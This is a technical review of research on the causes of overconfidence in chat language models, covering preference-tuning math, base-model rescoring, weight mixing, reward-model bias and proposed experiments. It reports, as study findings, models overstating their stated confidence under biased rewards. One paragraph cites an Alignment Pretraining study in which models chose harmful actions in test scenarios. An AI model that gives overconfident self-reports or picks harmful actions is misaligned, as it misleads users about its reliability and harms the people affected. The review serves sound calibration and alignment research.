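$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two answers and the untuned model gives both the same probability. With $\beta$ at 1, the tuned model gives the first answer 70% of the two answers' combined probability, matching people's preferences. With $\beta$ at 0.5 it gives 84%, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 it gives 99.98%. The objective therefore produces collapse when $\beta$ is small, even without a bug or overtraining. If each pair has only one verdict in the data, the model can fit $p = 1$ for that pair, and the formula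 then puts no limit on the odds.

The next step in the argument is less well supported. According to the paper, the collapse generalizes from pairs of replies to the letters of a multiple-choice question, so that the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right. Four preference-tuned models did have high ECEs on a mixture of MMLU and two other exam sets, from 0.14 for Vicuna (7B) to 0.20 for Mistral (7B). But a model that had become overconfident during instruction tuning would also have a high ECE on that test.

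The choice of models is also a problem. The researchers say they picked these four because each had undergone preference tuning and was notably badly calibrated. For Llama 3.1 (8B), they used a version tuned with DPO on the Tulu recipe instead of the official chat version, partly because the official version had decent calibration. Choosing badly calibrated models makes sense for testing a way to repair calibration, but it means we can't use the four ECEs to estimate how often preference tuning damages it.

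They repaired the calibration of the four preference-tuned models by training them further on 3,000 exam questions with the right letters as targets, which is a very narrow kind of instruction tuning. ECE on held-out questions fell for all four, from 0.195 to 0.024 for the Llama model and from 0.201 to 0.065 for Mistral, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. Training on example answers can therefore restore calibration as well as damage it. It presumably helped here because the examples closely resemble the test questions and all have correct answers, so the next-token penalty again favours calibrated probabilities on the kind of question being scored.

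More of the same training is not always better. When the researchers also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, and did nothing else to control calibration, accuracy reached about 90% but calibration was poor. Label smoothing helped less here than in the multilingual experiments. Further training the preference-tuned models with smoothing lowered the ECE only from 0.195 to 0.190 for Llama and from 0.201 to 0.187 for Mistral, although it lowered it more for OLMo 2. Smoothing may prevent overconfidence better than it removes it.

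Even a model without preference collapse could be miscalibrated. If 70% of people prefer "B" and "B" is right 40% of the time, a model that reproduces their preferences exactly is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

### The base model as a judge of the chat model's answers

Having base models rescore their chat versions' answers, as Tan and colleagues did, works much better on some question sets than on others. For Llama 3.1 (8B), it removed most of the calibration error on TriviaQA and lowered the ECE from 0.11 to 0.04 on MMLU. The ECE fell only from 0.45 to 0.25 on Natural Questions and from 0.53 to 0.30 on SQuAD, whose questions were written about Wikipedia passages. An ECE of 0.30 is worse than most chat models get on MMLU, so premise 1 needs checking on each new test.

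Some of the remaining error must come from how the confidence is computed. Tan and colleagues average the token probabilities. Suppose a model is unsure of a name and gives its first token a probability of 0.3, but given that token, it gives the next two 0.99 each. The probability of the whole name is 0.29, and the average is 0.76. On easy questions, where the model is right about three quarters of the time, the average may happen to match accuracy. On harder questions, accuracy drops but the later tokens are as predictable as ever. A base model with perfectly calibrated next-token probabilities could therefore still appear poorly calibrated on Natural Questions by this measure.

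The advantage of the base model persists in larger pairs. For Qwen2.5 (72B) on TriviaQA, rescoring still lowered the ECE from 0.21 to 0.04.

Tan and colleagues also found a way to get similar confidence estimates without running the base model each time. They recorded the final-layer activations of both models on the same questions and answers, and fitted a linear map from the chat model's activations to the base model's. Fitting the map doesn't require correct answers. The base model's output layer then turns the mapped activations into token probabilities. Averaged over three chat models and five datasets, the ECE was 0.37 for the chat models' own probabilities, 0.19 with the map and 0.16 with full rescoring by the base model.

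They take this as a sign that post-training does not entirely erase calibration information. The results for OLMo 2 fit that view. With the map, the ECE on TriviaQA was 0.058 after instruction tuning, 0.027 after DPO and 0.031 after reinforcement learning, so a good estimate was still possible after the later stages. But the map has millions of parameters and learns from the base model. It may be using the chat model's record of the text to reconstruct what the base model would have predicted, rather than uncovering a calibrated confidence that the chat model still has but does not express.

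### Mixing the two models' weights

A base model and its chat version have the same architecture, so one can combine their weights directly. In the simplest version, with base weights $\theta_b$ and chat weights $\theta_c$, the mixture is

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_b + \lambda\,\theta_c,$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 for the base model to 1 for the chat model. Hu and colleagues mostly used a variant that follows an arc instead of a straight line, and found similar patterns with both. For Gemma 3 (12B), the arc gave these results on MMLU-Pro, along with accuracy on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys instructions such as a minimum length:

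| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% |
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 0.08 | 20.9% |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.22 | 40.7% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.35 | 55.5% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% |
| 1 (chat) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% |

Calibration worsens steadily along the whole path between the two sets of weights, by around 0.05 for each tenth, with a jump of 0.10 at the end. The model does not suddenly become overconfident at any point. At 0.4 the mixture is more accurate than either original model. A change of temperature could never achieve this, so moving between the weights does more than sharpen or flatten the probabilities.

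Going back from 1 to 0.9 removes a fifth of the ECE and lowers the IFEval score by less than a point. The same step had a much larger effect in Llama 3.1 (8B). On BIG-Bench Hard, its ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.074, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 50.7% to 51.0%. Much of these chat models' overconfidence is therefore not needed for their performance on these tests, but it may be needed for other things. On ToxiGen, a toxic-text test where higher scores are safer, the same step lowered Gemma 3's score from 86.4 to 58.2.

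Mixing weights cannot show which stage of post-training caused the overconfidence. Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for everything that happens after pretraining, and the difference between the two sets of weights is the sum of all those changes. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.9 scales back the effects of the example answers, the preferences and any other rewards together. Comparisons can also mislead if a developer averages checkpoints before release. The chat model may then have a lower ECE than it had at the end of training, and two chat models with identical preference tuning could differ in calibration because of the averaging.

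## Study designs that can separate the two accounts

Suppose a study measures the same signal in both models, gives them comparable prompts, gets a readable answer to every question, and uses a chat model that differs from its base model only in preference tuning. The study would avoid every problem described so far, but it would still show only what tuning adds to a model trained on one particular body of text. Both models learned from that text, so comparing them cannot show how much it contributed.

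### What a shared corpus hides

Imagine that a developer pretrains the same model on two versions of its corpus. In the assertive version, writers state nearly everything flatly, as most do online. In the hedged version, the same writers add "probably" or "I'm not sure" where they have doubts. The developer then preference-tunes a copy of each model in exactly the same way. Researchers measure overconfidence as the confidence a model's wording conveys minus its accuracy, with these invented results:

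| Pretraining text | Before preference tuning | After preference tuning | Added by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Assertive | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

If real pretraining text is mostly assertive, an ordinary comparison of base and chat models covers only the bottom row. It finds that tuning adds 0.20, and this is true of models pretrained on assertive text. After hedged text, the same tuning adds only 0.08. If $A$ is 1 for assertive text and 0 for hedged text, and $T$ is 1 after tuning and 0 before, the four results are

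$$\text{gap} = 0.02 + 0.03A + 0.08T + 0.12AT.$$

The last term is an interaction, the part of the overconfidence that appears only when assertive text and preference tuning occur together. The 0.20 in the ordinary comparison is the sum of 0.08 from tuning alone and 0.12 from the interaction. Assigning the 0.12 to tuning alone is arbitrary, since the developer could have avoided it by changing either the text or the tuning.

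The same bottom row could occur with very different top rows. If the hedged models had also scored 0.05 and 0.25, the text would have had no effect. If they had scored 0.02 and 0.02, tuning would have had an effect only when the text was assertive. A researcher who has only the base-chat pair cannot tell these cases apart, even by asking more questions. The inherited disorder phenylketonuria poses the same difficulty. It damages the brain when a person has both the gene variants and a diet containing the amino acid phenylalanine. Among people who all eat an ordinary diet, the gene variants alone appear to cause the damage.

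Whether there is an interaction depends on the scale. In the invented results, tuning multiplies the gap by five after either kind of text, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. But this doesn't fix the ordinary comparison, because hedged text still lowers the tuned model's overconfidence from 0.25 to 0.10.

The table also omits instruction tuning. Suppose instruction tuning alone raised the gap after assertive text from 0.05 to 0.22, and preference tuning added the last 0.03. Comparing only the base and chat models would again show a rise of 0.20. In this third account, overconfidence comes mainly from imitating example answers.

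### What each account predicts

| Account | Token confidence | Verbalized confidence | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Calibrated in the base model on familiar kinds of question | Already too high in the base model | Already assertive in the base model, and less so after hedged text |
| Instruction tuning | Rises when the model trains on example answers | Rises at the same stage | Takes on the tone of the example answers |
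| Preference tuning | Rises when training rewards preferred answers | Rises if the reward favours high numbers | Loses its hedges if the reward penalizes them |

All three accounts predict that a finished chat model will sound too sure, and all three are compatible with a base model whose token confidence is well calibrated. People cite these two observations most often in this debate, but neither favours one account over another.

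The pretraining account does not cover how later training changes probabilities, so a rise in token confidence after tuning is good evidence about tuning but almost no evidence about where assertive wording comes from.

The accounts differ more on when overconfidence begins and on the effects of interventions. Most of the base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested gave overconfident percentages, which they should not do if such percentages begin with preference tuning. If the tone of the pretraining text matters, changing it should change the finished assistant, even when the later training is identical.

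### Comparing a released pair

The design that needs the least computing measures the same signals in a base model and the chat model made from it, using matched prompts. It estimates the total effect of post-training on each signal, given one corpus. The design assumes that the chat model was trained from the released base model and that the prompts do not favour either model. It needs no training, so it takes a few hours or days of computing.

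Most studies of this kind examine probabilities or stated confidence, but *Relying on the Unreliable* counts hedges and emphatic phrases. The researchers gave GPT-3 and Llama 2 models multiple-choice questions, mostly with an instruction to express certainty or uncertainty, and compared how often the replies contained emphatic phrases like "I'm certain" and hedges like "I'm not sure". The base models hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, while the models trained with RLHF did the reverse.

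The GPT-3 series also included a version with instruction tuning but no RLHF, and it followed the base model's pattern. The reversal therefore occurred at preference tuning, which is the best evidence on wording for the preference-tuning account. The pretraining account also doesn't easily explain why base models trained on assertive text preferred hedges when the prompt asked for some expression of certainty.

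This evidence has limits. The Llama 2 comparison combines instruction tuning with RLHF, so only three closed models from one company separate the stages, and outside researchers cannot check what else changed between them. Counting hedges also doesn't measure calibration, because a base model that adds "maybe" to right and wrong answers alike sounds less sure without being more informative. And without an instruction to express certainty, the chat models rarely used hedges or emphatic markers, so most of what users read contains neither.

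Plain statements also convey confidence. In another experiment in the same paper, 25 people saw the openings of an AI system's answers to hard questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. They relied on answers with plain openings such as "It's" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers whose openings expressed certainty. When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A comparison that counts only emphatic phrases would therefore miss most of the overconfident wording.

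### Tuning one base model in several ways

Researchers can also start from one base model and vary the training themselves. This identifies the effect of each training recipe on that model if the runs use the same amount of data, number of passes and learning rate. Training a model of around 8 billion parameters takes only a handful of GPUs, so it is practical to repeat each run with different random seeds.

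This design provides the clearest evidence for the instruction-tuning account, because Huang and colleagues made base models worse calibrated in most runs without any preference data. In studies of later stages, including Tan and colleagues' study of OLMo 2 checkpoints, the results depend on which signal is measured.

Two additions would make such experiments more informative. First, researchers could write two versions of the same example answers, one plain and one that hedges where the writer is unsure, and train a copy of the model on each. If wording follows the examples, the two copies should sound different but remain about equally accurate. Second, they could preference-tune a model on answer pairs in which the preferred answer is picked at random. Since each answer then has a 50% chance of being preferred, the optimal DPO model leaves the odds between the two unchanged. Any rise in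 confidence would then come from the extra training, including memorizing the random labels, rather than from people's preferences.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) presents a method that samples a model's answers, estimates its confidence in each assertion, adds a hedge that matches the estimate, and trains the model to reproduce the hedged replies. The training is meant to leave the probabilities of the asserted answers unchanged, so a researcher could use it to change tone while holding token confidence roughly constant. Success wouldn't show that chat tuning caused the assertive wording, since training can teach a model to hedge regardless of where its original habits came from.

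### Changing only the reward

The preference-tuning account depends on a reward for sounding sure. *Relying on the Unreliable* looked for such a reward in four datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters were therefore biased against hedges but did not favor emphasis.

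That bias is small, but preference tuning can amplify it. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. If that means 45.5% of pairs against 54.5%, the formula for the best DPO model multiplies the odds on the hedged answer by

$$\left(\frac{0.455}{0.545}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

which is 0.83 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.16 when $\beta$ is 0.1. With the smaller value, a mild dislike cuts the odds on hedged answers to a sixth.

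The reward model trained on those datasets showed stronger preferences. For questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. The responses apparently consisted of phrases such as "I think it's" without the name of a city, which would seldom have appeared in the reward model's training data, so the exact scores may mean little. But their order matches the raters' choices. It would also explain why RLHF models mostly give plain answers, and why their answers are emphatic rather than hedged when a prompt requires one or the other.

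If people hedge when they know less, hedged answers will contain more mistakes, so even a rater who cares only about accuracy will reject more of them. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) removed this confound by holding the answer constant. They appended a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy of a response and a low one (0 to 3) to another, then compared the copies using reward models. The models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, whether people had preferred or rejected the original response.

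Leng and colleagues then changed the reward and observed what reinforcement learning did. They started from a version of Llama 3 (8B) that had already undergone instruction tuning and trained it with PPO on 20,480 prompts. In three of the four runs, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. These are averages over their six test sets, with the models answering directly:

| Training after instruction tuning | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | Accuracy plus ECE |
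|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| PPO, no prompts asking for confidence | 54% | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| PPO, some prompts asking for confidence | 54% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| PPO-M: same prompts, corrected reward model | 54% | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| PPO-C: same prompts, adjusted reward | 54% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The last column is again an upper limit on average confidence. The model trained with the ordinary reward while stating its confidence had an ECE within about one percentage point of its error rate on every test set, so its stated confidence was apparently almost always 100%.

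For PPO-M, Leng and colleagues further trained the reward model on pairs of identical responses, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. They trained it to favor the high score when people had chosen the response and the low score when people had rejected it. PPO-M and PPO use the same prompts and differ only in the reward model, so comparing them is the cleanest test of the preference-tuning account in the experiment. Correcting the reward lowered the average ECE from 0.46 to 0.37, and ECE fell on all six test sets. This shows that a bias in the reward can cause overconfident percentages.

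PPO-C keeps the ordinary reward model but removes the stated confidence before scoring the response. If $\hat r$ is that score, $\bar r$ a running average of recent scores and $s$ the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Suppose the running average is 1. A response that scores 1.5 receives a reward of 1.9 if its stated confidence is 0.9 and 1.1 if its confidence is 0.1. A response that scores 0.5 receives 0.1 if its confidence is 0.9 and 0.9 if its confidence is 0.1. High confidence now increases the reward only when the response scores above average.

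This formula still does not reward calibration. It is linear in $s$, so a model does best by stating full confidence when its expected score is above average and no confidence when it is below average. Under the Brier score, by contrast, a model with a 70% chance of being right does best by stating 70%. PPO-C had the lowest average ECE of the five models, but longer training toward its reward might have pushed its stated confidences to the extremes.

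The top two rows of the table matter more for the argument about causes. In these Llama results, the ordinary PPO model had a lower ECE than the starting model on four of the six test sets, although Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO harms calibration. Accuracy had risen by nearly 3 points and stated confidence by about 1 point. The starting model was overconfident by around 43 points before any reinforcement learning, so most of the error in this model's stated confidence must have come from pretraining or instruction tuning. The experiment can't show which, because it didn't include a base model.

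The design assumes that retraining the reward model changed only how it treats confidence scores. It needs little compute, since Leng and colleagues used four GPUs. Its main limitation is that it measures only stated confidence scores. Ordinary preference data seldom contains requests for such scores, and the results may not apply to replies in which nobody asks for one. Repeating the experiment with plain and hedged versions of the same answer, and then scoring how confident the model's wording is when no score is requested, would address this limitation.

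### Prompting a base model to write like an assistant

A researcher can also change a model's style of answering without changing its weights. URIAL (Lin et al., 2023) puts short instructions and a few fixed examples of questions with polished assistant replies before the user's question. A base model continues the pattern and answers roughly as a chat model would. Lin and colleagues used URIAL to study reply quality, but it also gives calibration studies a third condition between a base model that completes exam questions and a chat model that converses.

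If a base model prompted to imitate an assistant sounds as overconfident as its chat version, then the overconfidence does not require a change to the weights. Post-training might only select a style that the base model could already produce. If the base model sounds less confident, the result is harder to interpret, because tuning might have added the overconfidence or the prompt might have produced a poor imitation of an assistant.

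The examples in the prompt can bias the result, because a base model shown only correct, unhedged replies may answer the test question in the same style. Researchers should therefore test several sets of examples, some unhedged and some hedged where the answer is doubtful, and report how much the result depends on them. They should also prefer a base model whose training data ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since later data may contain chatbots' replies.

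The design requires almost no resources and would make a sensible first test. However, like the released pair, it uses only one corpus, so it can show that the base model is able to write in an overconfident voice but not which text it learned that voice from.

### Changing the hedging in pretraining text

Measuring what the corpus contributes requires an experiment that alters the hedging in pretraining text, tunes the resulting models identically, and measures the certainty they express. Searches for such experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none, though one may exist. The usual evidence for the pretraining account is indirect.

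*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) compares models without RLHF in three languages: GPT-2 in English, the rinna models in Japanese and a model of Classical Chinese. None of them expressed significantly more uncertainty about unfamiliar questions than about familiar ones. The Japanese models, which were trained on Wikipedia, expressed uncertainty in under 1% of samples. The paper concludes that how often a model expresses uncertainty depends entirely on the habits of its training text. The results are consistent with this, but the corpora differ in language and subject as well as in hedging, the models are small, and the English test used only 30 questions.

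*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) correlates how often expressions of certainty appear in news articles, research papers, Reddit comments and other text with how often commercial chat models use them. Even a strong correlation would not identify the cause, because those models were also post-trained on answers that people wrote or ranked.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried more directly to connect a model's stated confidence with its training data. For each answer they retrieved ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence. They then compared each example's gradient, the direction in which training on it would push the model, with the gradient for the model's own answer and stated confidence.

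For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model, examples about the question's subject won 0.78 comparisons for every one they lost, so text about confidence in general seemed to matter more. For the 7-billion-parameter version the ratio was 1.42, which suggests the opposite. The larger model's ratio was also similar for pretraining data (0.75) and post-training data (0.80), so the results do not favour either account. Xia and colleagues caution that individual estimates of this kind are sometimes poor predictors of the effect of retraining the model.

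Some evidence suggests that explicitly marked text can teach a model a useful signal. The models in *It's All Training* (2026) learned from synthetic reasoning in which symbols mark individual claims as confident or uncertain. In models with 350 million parameters or more, statements were less accurate after reasoning dominated by uncertainty symbols than after reasoning dominated by confidence symbols. For a model with 56 million parameters, factual precision was 0.17 in both cases. This comparison is between replies from the same model, so it doesn't show how that model would have turned out without the symbols in its training data. The effect of special symbols also need not carry over to ordinary prose.

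The best template for a proper experiment comes from research on a behaviour other than calibration. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) varied what the training text said about AI systems. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well or badly. Every model then received the same instruction tuning and DPO. Before that tuning, a model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action in 45% of test scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained with documents about well-behaved systems. After tuning, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the figures were 34% and 9%.

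Before tuning, the model that had been pretrained on text about badly behaved systems chose the harmful action 51% of the time, more often than the ordinary model, but after tuning it did so less often than the ordinary model. An effect of pretraining text can therefore reverse after identical later training. If hedging behaves similarly, researchers could not use either the untuned models or an ordinary base-chat comparison to predict how the finished assistants would sound.

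Applying this design to hedging requires at least three versions of the training text: one with plain statements, one with hedges on the doubtful claims, and one with the same number of hedges placed at random. A model trained on randomly placed hedges might hedge everything, which would lower its average worded confidence without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A single model should do the rewriting for all three versions, including the plain one, so that the rewriter's style cannot explain a difference in results. The facts must stay the same across versions, or accuracy will change along with tone.

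The design identifies the effect of a particular change in pretraining text on models that then receive the same tuning. Each full run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. They got most of the benefit by adding documents about well-behaved systems only during the last tenth of pretraining. If GPU time is proportional to tokens, that tenth takes about 1,800 hours. Adding hedged text only at the end assumes that a model will respond to it as strongly as it would have at the start, which may not be true after the model has read 500 billion tokens of assertive prose.

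### Crossing pretraining with tuning

A crossed design combines every version of the text with every version of the tuning. It is the only one of these designs that estimates the interaction in the invented example, and it needs all four cells to do so. With $g$ for the overconfidence gap, the interaction is

$$(g_{\text{assertive, tuned}} - g_{\text{assertive, untuned}}) - (g_{\text{hedged, tuned}} - g_{\text{hedged, untuned}}),$$

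or 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12.

Estimating the interaction takes more runs than estimating the effect of tuning alone, because the errors of all four cells accumulate. Suppose gaps vary independently between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03. With one run per cell, the standard error of the interaction is twice that, or 0.06, so a true value of 0.12 would be barely distinguishable from zero. With three runs per cell, the standard error falls to about 0.035. Both pretraining and tuning have to be repeated with different seeds, or differences between pretraining runs will look like effects of the text.

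Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a crossed design to study cognitive biases such as anchoring. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo (7B) and T5 (11B), on each of two instruction datasets with three random seeds, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028, on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups. Community-made versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

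For calibration, this is only an encouraging precedent. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and corpora, so "pretraining" here means everything about the starting model. Itzhak and colleagues also used LoRA, which may have helped preserve the original differences. They swapped instruction datasets between existing models, which cost far less than training new ones, and they describe pretraining one model on different corpora as costly and unrealistic. Tice and colleagues have since done that at a useful size.

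### A protocol

A workable experiment would start from an open model of about 7 billion parameters whose developer has published a checkpoint from before the last tenth of pretraining. From there, researchers would complete pretraining on 50 billion tokens in three versions. About 10 billion of those tokens would be rewritten encyclopedia entries, textbook passages and forum answers, with plain statements, warranted hedges or random hedges. Three seeds for each version make nine runs, or around 16,000 H100 hours by the estimate above, which is less than one full run by Tice and colleagues. Each of the nine models then goes through six kinds of tuning:

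| Tuning arm | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| None | The text alone |
| Instruction tuning on plain answers | Imitation of example answers |
| Instruction tuning on the same answers with warranted hedges | The tone of the examples |
| Plain instruction tuning, then DPO on ordinary verdicts | Human preferences |
| Plain instruction tuning, then DPO on pairs with matched hedging | Preferences without the dislike of hedges |
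| Plain instruction tuning, then DPO on shuffled verdicts | Extra training without preferences |

People should write the example answers, because answers from an existing chatbot could introduce its overconfidence into every arm of the study. In the pairs with matched hedging, both answers hedge equally often, so neither can be preferred for hedging less.

All models receive the same plain-text prompts, with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels. The study uses several wordings of each prompt, both with no examples and with five. If it scores the wording of replies, half of the example replies are hedged and half are not. A second test uses each tuned model's chat template to show what users would encounter, but the main comparison excludes those results.

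The researchers record four signals of confidence on the same questions: the probability of the answer letter, agreement in meaning among 50 samples at temperature 1, the percentage the model states for its own answer, and the wording of its reply. To measure wording, they use a prompt that does not mention confidence and ask human readers to estimate how likely the writer of each reply is to be right. The answer is blanked out so that the readers' own knowledge cannot influence their estimates. The main result for each signal is average confidence minus accuracy on the chosen answers. The researchers also report AUROC, which distinguishes warranted hedges from random ones, because both could lower average confidence by the same amount.

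Before running any model, the researchers remove test questions whose answers appear in the rewritten passages. They keep everything else and put refusals in a separate category, since a refusal is neither a confident answer nor a hedged one. If a program can extract a signal from fewer than 95% of an arm's outputs, the researchers treat comparisons using that arm and signal as inconclusive. They decide in advance the smallest difference they will treat as important, such as 0.03, and calculate confidence intervals by resampling both seeds and questions.

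It would count against the pretraining account if plain text and text with warranted hedges led to the same gaps in wording and stated confidence, both before and after tuning, with the whole interval for the difference inside ±0.03. That conclusion holds only if the rewriting worked, so the untuned models must at least hedge differently when they continue an ordinary document. Even then, the result would apply only to late pretraining, and a critic could reasonably object that the 50 billion tokens came too late.

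The preference-tuning account would lose support if ordinary verdicts did not increase the gaps left by instruction tuning, after any of the three texts. If shuffled verdicts increased the gaps as much as ordinary ones, extra training would be the better explanation. If ordinary verdicts increased the gaps, but not when the pairs were matched for hedging, that would support the specific claim that raters' dislike of hedges is responsible.

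The clearest evidence against the instruction-tuning account would be finding the same gaps in the untuned models and the models trained on plain answers. It would also count against the account if assistants trained on plain example answers and those trained on hedged ones worded their answers with equal confidence.

Several of these effects may appear together. If ordinary preference tuning raised the wording gap by 0.20 after plain text and by 0.08 after text with warranted hedges, both the text and the tuning would be causes of the overconfidence, and there would be no fair way to assign each a percentage of it.
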